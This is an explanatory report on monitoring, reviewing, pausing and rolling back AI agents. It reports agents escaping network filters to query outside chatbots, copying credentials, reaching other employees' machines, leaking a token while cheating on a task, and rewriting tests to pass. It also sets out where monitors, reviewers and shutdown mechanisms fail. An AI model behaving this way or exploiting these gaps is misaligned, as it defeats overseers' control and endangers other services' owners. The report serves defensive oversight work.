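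Some critics think better blocking misses the larger problem. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing its failures, but does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to escape their restrictions and keep getting better at it. A simple calculation supports his view. If the chance that each attempt passes rises from 17% to 40%, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds rises to 78%. Counting refusals and judging sequences of actions can limit what a persistent agent achieves in one session, but won't make it less persistent in the next.

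A successful block can hide that persistence. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a blocked action shows only that a safeguard intervened, and that safety tests rarely measure attempted violations. An organisation that records only completed harm would see no difference between a coding agent that never tried to take the password and one that tried three times.

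In the credential case, the monitor should block the copy, explain that the password belongs to another service, and let the agent continue. If the agent then uses a simulated database for the test, or asks the programmer for access, the block has worked and the repair can go on. If it looks for another way to get the same password, the monitor should treat that as part of the first attempt, even if the new command looks different. If it rewrites the test to pass without checking anything, the repair is worthless, and a monitor that watches only for stolen credentials would miss the problem.

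The agent shouldn't get unlimited tries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that permanently blocks the call once the agent runs out of retries, and sends a person the full history along with every explanation the agent received. That history is more useful to the programmer than the last refused command, because it shows whether the agent was trying to fix the test or get the password.

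## Sending the case to a human reviewer

If an agent keeps getting blocked, or a monitor flags something that software can't resolve, a person usually has to decide what to do. The reviewer can allow the action, refuse it, allow a narrower version, or escalate the case to someone with more knowledge or authority. The reviewer can decide without first working out the agent's motive. In the credential case, the reviewer has to decide whether this agent may use this password to repair this test.

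### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs more than a command and an "approve" button to judge a flagged action. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends including the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and the history of the run. The reviewer also needs the original task, because an action that is reasonable in one task can be outside the scope of another.

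| On the screen | In the credential case |
|---|---|
| The task | "Fix the failing test", in the programmer's own words |
| The action | Copy another service's password into the test's settings |
| The steps before it | The test couldn't reach its database, the agent searched the project's folders, and the monitor has already refused two similar commands |
| The likely effect | The agent could log in to the other service, and so could anyone who can open the settings file |
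| If nobody answers | The command stays blocked, and a second reviewer receives the case after 30 minutes |

Reviewers aren't always available to respond. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit for each request, after which the system contacts someone else or falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking by default may leave an agent idle overnight, but approving by default would let it act without review. If the action has already run, pausing the session would be a safe default.

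Deciding how to present the agent's reasoning is harder. Reasoning can expose a problem that the command doesn't, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, but it can also contain a persuasive excuse. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic thinks the longer transcript let the agent's framing influence the decision more. The test was on a model, but a tired person may be just as easy to persuade. A sensible screen would therefore show the task, the action and its effect first, and label the reasoning as the agent's own account.

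### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the company with 1,000,000 agent sessions runs that many every day. Its monitor raises 1,009 flags a day, of which 9 are real. At 10 minutes per flag, reviewing every flag takes about 168 hours a day, which requires about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends, the company would need about 29 people working five days a week, and that leaves no time for breaks, holidays or bursts of flags.

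Ten minutes may be too short. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating cyberattacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At 20 minutes, the company would need 42 reviewers a day. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized organisation receiving 4,500 security alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts at 10 minutes per alert.

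Few security teams are that large. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. If those seven did all the work in an eight-hour day, they spent about two minutes on each alert they investigated. A company that sells AI for security teams commissioned the survey, and a vendor sponsored the SANS paper. Both sponsors benefit from the impression that human teams are overwhelmed.

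The usual way to reduce the work is triage, which often means reviewing the most severe flags first. Reviewing only the top 10%, or 101 flags, would take the company about 17 hours a day, which is enough work for two people. But severity can be a poor guide to which flags are real. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested triage on eight sets of security alerts in which they knew which alerts came from attacks. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and the top 10% by severity contained about 29 of them. In another, 51 of 1,819 were real, and the top 10% contained only about 8, compared with about 5 in a random 10%. With results like these, the two reviewers would see about 6 of the company's 9 real flags in the first case and only 1 or 2 in the second.

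Uetz and colleagues did much better when they combined severity with four other signals: how many alerts involved the same machine at around the same time, how many types of alert these included, how rare each type was, and whether it occurred at irregular times. The combined score put 43 of the 44 real alerts and 50 of the 51 in the top 10%. Most of the datasets came from test networks with simulated users, so a working company might see smaller gains. The best version also used alerts that arrived after the one it was ranking, which can delay a decision by half an hour. That would be too slow for a command waiting to run, but acceptable for reviewing a session after it ends.

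The same idea could apply to agents. Several different low-severity flags from one agent within an hour should go to a reviewer together.

The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure from a vendor's analysis of 25 million alerts, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert rated low-severity or informational. This figure is compatible with the results from Uetz and colleagues because one attack can produce many alerts, so a team that misses some may still catch the attack. The reviewers in Uetz and colleagues' study also had time for only a tenth of the alerts, which could leave out many that weren't rated low.

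A company can test its triage by reviewing a random sample of the flags it would otherwise skip. A 5% sample of the other 908 would add about 45 flags a day, nearly a full workload for one more reviewer. If three real cases a day were going unseen, reviewers would find one in the sample about once a week.

### How false alarms affect people

These staffing figures assume that reviewers are as attentive to their last flag of the day as to their first. Each of the 21 reviewers would handle about 48 flags per shift, and at least 12 reviewers would see no real case that day.

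Hospital monitors produce many alarms that are false or need no response. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million monitor alarms for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

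People who hear many unnecessary alarms may develop alarm fatigue and start to respond slowly or ignore alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. They measured how long a nurse took to check on a patient when an alarm went off and no clinician was in the room. They then compared this time with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

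| Recent alarms needing no action | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to 647 alarms. On the ward, 1% of alarms for clinical conditions required action, which is close to the 0.9% of the company's flags that are real. The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, so it can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays.

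In a later study, Bonafide and colleagues found that response time rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Compounded over eight hours, that increase would roughly triple the response time. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Some of the slowness may be sensible prioritising, which works as long as the alarms are labelled correctly.

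*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies. In one, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That figure is self-reported, and the review included studies regardless of quality.

There is less evidence on security teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the scores their tools provide. At one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. But few of the survey's 87 main studies tested a remedy in a working security centre. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for experiments on security analysts, noted that few quantitative experiments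 on analysts' performance had been published.

Automation bias is a different problem, in which people rely too heavily on an automated aid. They may follow its advice when it is wrong, or miss a problem because it didn't warn them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the classic review, found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The review also found that people check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent this.

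Alarm fatigue and automation bias can both lead a reviewer to dismiss a flag. After a morning of false flags, a reviewer is already inclined to dismiss the next one, and the suggestion "likely false positive" gives them another reason to do so. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected if both see the same suggestion.

### How often people simply approve

Anthropic originally reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and users should approve them.

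An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

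Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Programmers whose own files are at risk might be more careful or more hurried. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

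Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with constant requests to approve individual commands. The figure doesn't measure how well people notice danger, because a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

AWS advises dividing actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, carry out medium-risk actions while an operator is aware of them, and wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. A user can reduce approval requests by approving a type of action in advance, but it is easy to approve too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically approved shell commands, and many of these rules allowed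 practically anything. AWS recommends limiting each advance approval to a specific command, setting or resource. For high-risk actions, it recommends either ruling out advance approval or asking for it again at fixed intervals.

### The user or a safety team

The user often has information that nobody else has. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent found a job with a similar name and tried to delete it. The user could tell at a glance whether it was the right job, while someone on a central safety team would probably have to ask the user.

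Sending flags to users also spreads the work. If the company has 5,000 programmers, each would receive about one flag every five days, instead of 21 people each receiving 48 a day. But a programmer would see a real case only about once every 18 months, with more than 100 false flags in between, and so would get little practice at recognising one.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model lets the user decide whether a pause was a false alarm. The drawback is that the user usually wants the task finished, which gives them a reason to call the pause a false alarm.

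A user also can't give permission on behalf of other people. In one of the low-severity cases that this monitor missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, tried to connect to other OpenAI employees' machines. The user couldn't have authorized that access even if the monitor had asked. In the credential case, the programmer can say whether they approved the use of the password, but the owner of the other service should decide whether to allow it.

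A safety team is better placed to see patterns. If three programmers each receive a flag about a copied password, each may reasonably treat it as a one-off, while a team that sees all three flags can check whether the same model triggered them. The team also has no deadline for the repair. But it lacks context, so it could block legitimate work or spend most of its 10 minutes finding out what the task was.

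It therefore makes sense to choose the reviewer based on what the action affects. The user can decide about actions that stay inside their own project, and the owner of any other system should decide whether the agent may access it. Attempts to disable a monitor, leave a sandbox or get round an earlier refusal should go to the safety team. The user can supply context in those cases but shouldn't be able to dismiss the flag on their own. The team may also halt the run if it has been given that authority. If 5% of the company's flags went to the safety team, it would receive about 50 a day, roughly a day's work for one person.

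### Letting an AI do part of the review

An AI reviewer can read every flag without getting tired, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it can be much better than a distracted person. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A specialist who examined a few flags carefully would probably help more, but the result is a good reason not to have people review every command.

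AI can also reduce the number of flags that people need to see. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick decision, then reconsiders anything it was about to block. According to Anthropic, the second step cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. If a second check reduced the company's flags in the same proportions, about 8 real flags and 47 false ones would remain. People could review those in about 9 hours instead of 168, but the second check would miss one more real case a day.

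The main objection is that the assistant may share the agent's faults. If both run on the same or similar models, the assistant may accept the same bad justification the agent did. The same planted instruction could also mislead both. For this reason, AWS says that fixed rules should decide how risky a request is, and that the assessment of a language model exposed to the same untrusted content should be only an optional input. For example, a rule could send every flag about a credential to a person, whatever the assistant recommends.

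An assistant's average error rate doesn't show whether its mistakes are random or concentrated in one type of attempt. Suppose it wrongly dismisses one real flag in nine. If its mistakes are random, reviewers will still see most attempts of every type. But if it always dismisses the same type, reviewers will never see that type, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

The experiment gives weak evidence that reviewers can share blind spots. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, and two similar models might share even more blind spots. An organisation can look for shared blind spots by using a different model as the assistant and having people check a random sample of the flags the assistant dismisses.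 Such checks may be uncommon. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, and warns that confident, well-presented answers can go unchallenged.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. The user is the best person to correct that mistake. In the credential case, an assistant could gather the evidence and ask the programmer whether they had approved the use of the password. If they had not, the command should stay blocked and the case should go to the owner of the other service.

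## Pausing the agent, the run or the deployment

While a reviewer considers one command, the agent can continue with everything else unless someone pauses it. Whoever orders the pause has to decide how many agents to include and which of their abilities to cut off.

### How many agents to pause

A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, so "pause the agent" can mean several things.

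| Scope | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The agent that triggered the flag | Other agents, including those on the same task |
| All copies on a task | Every agent with that assignment | The same model on other tasks |
| A training run | The agents' attempts at training tasks, and the updates to the model that follow from them | Other runs, and finished versions of the model |
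| A model version | All use of that version | Older and sibling versions, which may have the same fault |
| Every tool-using workload | All agents that can run code or use tools, whatever their task | Models that only answer in text |

OpenAI used most of these scopes in 2026. It first paused all internal access to its long-running model, and later relied on a monitor that can pause a single session. The widest pauses followed escapes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded right after the Hugging Face incident by pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the other workloads one at a time.

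How much to pause depends on what caused the problem and which agents share that cause. If one programmer's badly worded instruction misled one agent, pausing that agent's session is enough. If the cause is a hole in a network, every agent on that network can use it, including agents on a different model, so pausing one model version would leave the hole open to the others.

### What to cut off

An agent needs its model's output, its tools, its credentials and usually a network. Responders can cut off any of these, but each option leaves something running.

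Without the model's output, the agent can't choose a new step. But a program it has already started can finish without the model. If the coding agent launched a script to copy a hundred files, the script may copy all of them after the model stops producing output.

When responders cut off the tools, the scaffolding blocks every new tool call. The model can still write text, so an investigator can ask it what it was doing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* warns that telling an agent to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. The scaffolding's block works even if the agent disobeys, but programs the agent has already started keep running unless someone ends them separately.

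Cancelling credentials stops both the agent and any program it left behind from using them, but responders can cancel only the credentials they know about. Some services also keep an existing login open after a password changes, so responders have to end those logins too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Stopping the model would not have made the token safe, because by then anyone could have copied it.

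Cutting the network confines whatever is still running to its own machine, but it can still damage files there. The cut also has to be complete, and it is hard to be sure of that in advance. OpenAI now applies this measure permanently to its riskiest work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company trains frontier models with no live internet access and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet.

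All of these methods rely on software, which depends on the hardware it runs on. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 for kill switches built into the hardware of AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He was concerned that current safety work is based on the assumption that operators can shut systems down, though he did not claim they had lost that ability. A hardware switch would be a useful last resort, but it would probably stop a lot of harmless work on the same machines, so operators would still need a way to stop a single job.

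### The incident of 20 September 2026

The alert-to-stop time runs from the monitor's alert to the moment the agent can no longer act. In that time, someone acknowledges the alert, someone decides what to do, and a person or an automated system carries out the decision. The agent is also acting during detection, before the alert, so any estimate of the harm should include that time.

The time can divide very unevenly, as it did in an OpenAI training run in September. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its search tool didn't return enough information, it found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's incident report, gives the company's timeline.

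| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent receives its first outside answer | |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert at the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | The run stops | 149 |

The agent could act for 164 minutes after its first outside answer, and 91% of that time came after a person had acknowledged the alert. The alert-to-stop time was 152 minutes. TechSpot's rounder figures agree with this timeline. It reports an alert within 15 minutes, an acknowledgement three minutes later, and a manual stop about two and a half hours after that. An automatic shutdown should have stopped the run sooner, but it failed.

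Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* relays a later description in which OpenAI gives the two short intervals and presents them as a success, because the team could investigate while the run was still under way. The speed of the alert is an achievement, but the run should not have continued for so long. Anyone who hears only those two intervals would think that OpenAI had contained the agent in under 20 minutes.

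The failed shutdown explains why the run didn't stop automatically, but not why people took so long to stop it. Stopping a run by hand shouldn't normally take hours, so people probably spent most of the 149 minutes deciding, or waiting for someone to decide. Mediafax reports that the delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening, which fits this explanation. Counting from the alert, the run continued for about two hours past OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing its most severe alerts.

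Mediafax also reports that OpenAI had misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes took this as a sign that the agent's attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services. The September agent never identified the author either. A responder should ask whether the agent crossed the boundary, separately from whether it got anything useful.

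The damage seems to have been small. The agent sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions. Fourteen of those contained clues from its task, and in the other four it looked for other ways to search or reach the web. No response to the alert could have recalled the questions the agent had already sent.

Detection can take much longer than 12 minutes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI checks frontier training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. An action near the start of a two-hour turn could therefore go unchecked for almost two hours. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If misbehaviour is equally likely at any moment, the average wait would then be 15 minutes or less, plus the time the reviewing models take. More frequent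 checks use more computing, and OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring already used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered.

A delay matters more when harm builds up quickly. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its newer monitors, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Nobody has published an independent validation of the replay, but if it is right, responders could have spent two and a half hours deciding and still have prevented the breach. In September the agent crossed the boundary before the alert, so it was already outside while responders decided what to do.

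### What Control Room stops

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its research jobs. A job might be a training run, an evaluation or a batch of data processing. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
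3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitor tells Control Room to withdraw that permission, and the engine refuses the job's later requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many projects and changes constantly. Requests can pass through the engine by only a few routes, so researchers don't have to build a stop mechanism into every experiment. The check also avoids a weakness of ordinary shutdown commands, which often work only if the job ends itself.

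The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system handles the huge number of permission checks by temporarily storing recent answers in a cache. An engine may therefore briefly act on a recent approval after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcement, which counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene". CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* gives a more precise starting point, the moment Control Room receives the instruction. The difference between the two starting points is negligible if a monitor sends the instruction itself, but it could be several minutes if a person first has to find out which job the agent belongs to.

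The figure covers only the last part of the time between alert and stop. Suppose Control Room had been running on 20 September. If the monitor had ordered the stop along with its alert, the agent would have lost access to its model about 13 minutes after its first outside answer, instead of 164. If people had used their full 30 minutes to decide, the stop would have come after about 43 minutes. If they had still taken two and a half hours, Control Room would have saved almost no time.

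In 35 seconds, an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more. If all 700 agents that joined the July attack worked at that pace, they could make 4,900 calls in that time.

Control Room also cuts off only the model's output. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running after it loses permission, so programs the agent started could continue, and its credentials would still work. The stop applies to every model and engine used under the same job identifier, but it doesn't reach a different job whose agents have read messages from the first. Responders who stop one job still have to check for programs that are still running, cancel credentials and look for other jobs that were in contact with it.

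The system covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, not the models the public uses, which the company has separate ways to take out of service. A job that never registered would escape the check if it could reach a model by another route. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

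The design is a clear improvement on what failed in September, but there is little public evidence for it. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### Testing whether agents really stop

The September shutdown presumably looked adequate until someone needed it. A stand-down drill can reveal problems earlier. Homeland Security News Wire defines it as a test in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations shouldn't give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey such an order.

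A useful drill interrupts agents during real work, in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. For the coding agent, the tester might order the stop while a script is copying files. The tester then checks whether the model still responds, whether the script is still copying, whether the agent's password still opens the database, and whether the machine can still reach the network. The tester should also record the time of the last successful action, since that is when the agent actually stopped. The drill should sometimes begin with a staged alert instead of a direct order, because a shutdown that works by hand may still fail to trigger automatically.

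Homeland Security News Wire says that drills must include agents working as a team. Its example is the July incident, in which METR (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by agents that were supposed to work separately. Testing those agents one at a time would not have shown what the group could do. A group drill should therefore check whether an agent that missed the order to pause can hand the work to another agent, or restart one that obeyed.

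The more agents there are, the harder it is to stop them all. If a stop works on each agent 99.9% of the time, independently, the chance of stopping all 700 agents in a group is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. One remaining agent may be enough to continue an attack if the others have left their discoveries where it can read them. Stopping the agents at a shared point, such as the inference engine, avoids this problem because withdrawing permission once applies to the whole job, but a fault there could leave every agent running.

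A few successful drills prove little about rare failures. If an organisation runs 30 independent drills and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because a stop mechanism that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of passing all 30. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 drills without a failure, which is a good reason to automate them.

### What a pause costs

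Stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave things worse than finishing or never starting. If a coding agent is stopped after renaming a setting in 12 of the 20 files that use it, the program may not run. An agent that handles orders might be stopped after charging a customer but before recording the sale.

A gentler stop lets the agent reach a safe point first. That suits a pause for maintenance, but it is a poor choice when the agent is under suspicion, because it gives the agent more time and relies on it to use that time as intended. Ordinary software can instead prevent some work from being left half-finished. For example, the order system could charge a card and record the sale in a single step, so that a sudden stop leaves either both done or neither.

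A pause also loses any work the agent hadn't saved. Training runs save their state regularly, so a run that saves every hour loses half an hour of work on average when it stops abruptly. The idle time can cost more. If a run costs $20,000 an hour and its computers can't do anything else in the meantime, a three-hour pause costs $60,000. According to TechSpot, OpenAI will not resume training the model from the September incident and plans a fresh run instead. Pausing the run would have cost far less than abandoning it.

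A broad pause can interrupt the work needed to end it. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests the pause had delayed some of that work too.

Pausing an agent can harm the people who depend on it. If a company's agent answers urgent support requests, for example, customers may get no reply until staff take over. The company should plan that handover in advance, or its responders will be reluctant to stop the agent.

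Frequent unnecessary pauses also make people distrust the monitor, much as nurses respond more slowly to alarms after many that needed no action. Staff might approve every request to resume without reading it, or move urgent work to a tool that nobody monitors.

### Whether software should stop agents by itself

Speed is the main argument for fully automatic shutdown. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". In September, 149 minutes passed between acknowledgement and stop, during which an agent making one tool call every five seconds could make about 1,800 calls. Automatic shutdown also works at night and isn't delayed by reluctance to annoy the research team or by pressure to finish the run on time.

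False alarms are the main argument against pausing. The company in the earlier example receives about 1,000 false flags a day. If each one paused a single session and wasted $25 of a programmer's time, they would cost $25,000 a day, which may be worth paying to interrupt nine serious cases. Pausing a $20,000-an-hour training run for half an hour each time would cost $10 million a day.

Automatic shutdown also gives attackers a way to stop the agent. An attacker who plants text in a project file might fail to steal anything but still make the agent behave suspiciously enough to trigger a shutdown. If a company relies on the agent to keep a service running, the shutdown could disrupt that service.

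People may also become less alert when they expect software to act. Someone who acknowledges an alert and believes the run will shut down automatically has little reason to stop it by hand. It isn't known whether this happened in September, but the risk is a reason for the alert screen to show whether the agent has stopped.

Developers also have to choose what happens when the stopping system itself breaks down. Control Room is designed to "fail closed", meaning that if it becomes unavailable, the inference engines refuse all requests that depend on it. The Insider reports that this was already in force for frontier research in November and would soon cover the rest. If such a service worked 99.9% of the time, its failures would halt research for almost nine hours a year. That is disruptive, but letting requests through would be worse for dangerous work, because an attacker or an agent could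 disable the control and carry on.

Automatic pausing is easiest to justify when the pause is narrow and the alert is severe. A rule that paused sessions only at the highest alert level would have interrupted nobody in the first five months of OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents. Training runs may produce more such alerts, but a pause is still far less disruptive than a shutdown that destroys the run. While the agent is stopped, people can investigate and decide whether to resume it or pause others as well. If nobody responds, the agent stays stopped, whereas in September it kept working.

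This arrangement depends on the monitor rating the alert correctly. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's review after the September incident found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity. An automatic pause reserved for the highest level would have let some of those agents continue. Some actions should therefore trigger a pause whatever severity the monitor assigns. A confirmed connection from a sealed environment to the outside is an obvious candidate, because it can be established from network records without judging what the agent intended.

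## Undoing what the agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Its edits stay in the files, its messages stay in other people's inboxes, and any password it copied keeps working until someone changes it. How much people can undo depends on the type of action and on what they saved beforehand.

### Which actions people can undo

An action is reversible if another action can return everything to the way it was. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper about agents that change course during a task, writes this as

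exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here a is the action, a⁻¹ is the action that reverses it, and "id" (for identity) means that carrying out both leaves everything unchanged. An action is compensable if it can't be fully reversed but another action can offset most of the harm. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

| Class | Example | What responders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent edits a file, and the project keeps every earlier version | Restore the earlier version |
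| Compensable | The agent pays a supplier twice | Ask for the second payment back, and accept the delay and any bank fee |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a patient's medical records to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them and warn the patient, though the stranger may already have read them |

Preparation can make an irreversible action reversible. Deleting the only copy of an email is irreversible, but *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the software running the agent could save a copy first. A reversible action can also become irreversible if nobody corrects it soon enough. If an agent puts the wrong price on a website, the company can correct the page in a minute, but it still has to deal with everyone who has already ordered.

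### Checkpoints, logs and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. A transaction log is a list of every change since then, in order. Rollback usually combines them:

1. Software saves a checkpoint before the agent starts work, and more at regular intervals.
2. Between checkpoints, the log records each change and who made it.
3. After a problem, responders use the log to find the agent's first bad change.
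4. They restore the last checkpoint before that change, then replay the good changes that came after the checkpoint.

Suppose the last checkpoint is from 09:00 and the agent's first bad change came at 10:40. Restoring the checkpoint alone would lose everybody's work from the 100 minutes before that change. With the log, responders can recover that work, and perhaps later changes by other people if those don't depend on the agent's.

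This works only for systems that the organisation controls. Restoring its own database won't bring back a payment from somebody else's bank account, so the payment needs a compensating action. The idea comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987). *Sagas* proposes splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between, so that the long transaction doesn't tie up resources and delay shorter ones. The database guarantees that either the whole saga finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

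Each transaction T in the saga has its own compensating transaction C, as DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* explains. If a saga fails after three steps, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

For example, an agent arranging a business trip might reserve a hotel room, buy a train ticket and email the itinerary to a client before someone stops it. To compensate, the company tells the client to ignore the email, returns the ticket and cancels the room. Working backwards is safer because later steps often depend on earlier ones. This doesn't fully restore the original state, because the client has read the email and the railway may have kept a $20 fee.

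Compensating actions can also fail, so someone has to check each one. If an agent took ten steps and each compensating action independently has a 99% chance of working, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails.

Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm. If an agent pays an invoice at 10:05 and responders restore its records to their 10:00 state, the invoice looks unpaid and the agent may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that found five such failure modes across five agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a bypassed malware check. The remedy is to record outside actions in a log that the rollback doesn't change. If each payment also has a unique number, the bank can ignore a second request with the same number.

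### Repairing the credential case

Suppose the coding agent copies the other service's password into the test's settings at 10:00. At 10:05, the company's software automatically saves the settings file to a shared folder. At 10:10, the agent logs in to the other service and creates an access key, which programs can use instead of a password. The programmer sees the flag and restores the settings file at 11:00.

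The project's files now look exactly as they did before the agent started. But the password still works, anyone who can open the shared folder can read it, and the access key may keep working even after someone changes the password. A proper repair takes more steps:

1. Cancel the password, end every login that used it and issue a new one to the people who need it. This comes first because it makes every copy useless, including those that nobody has found.
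2. Save the logs, then restore the settings file and anything else the agent changed.
3. Search for other copies of the password in the shared folder, the project's version history, the test output and the agent's own transcript.
4. Check the other service's login records, starting from when the agent first read the password rather than when it copied it. If the service keeps no such records, assume that someone used the password.
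5. Look for what the agent left behind, such as the access key, new accounts, running scripts and tasks scheduled for later.
6. Give the agent or the programmer a password for a test database, so that the original repair can go ahead.

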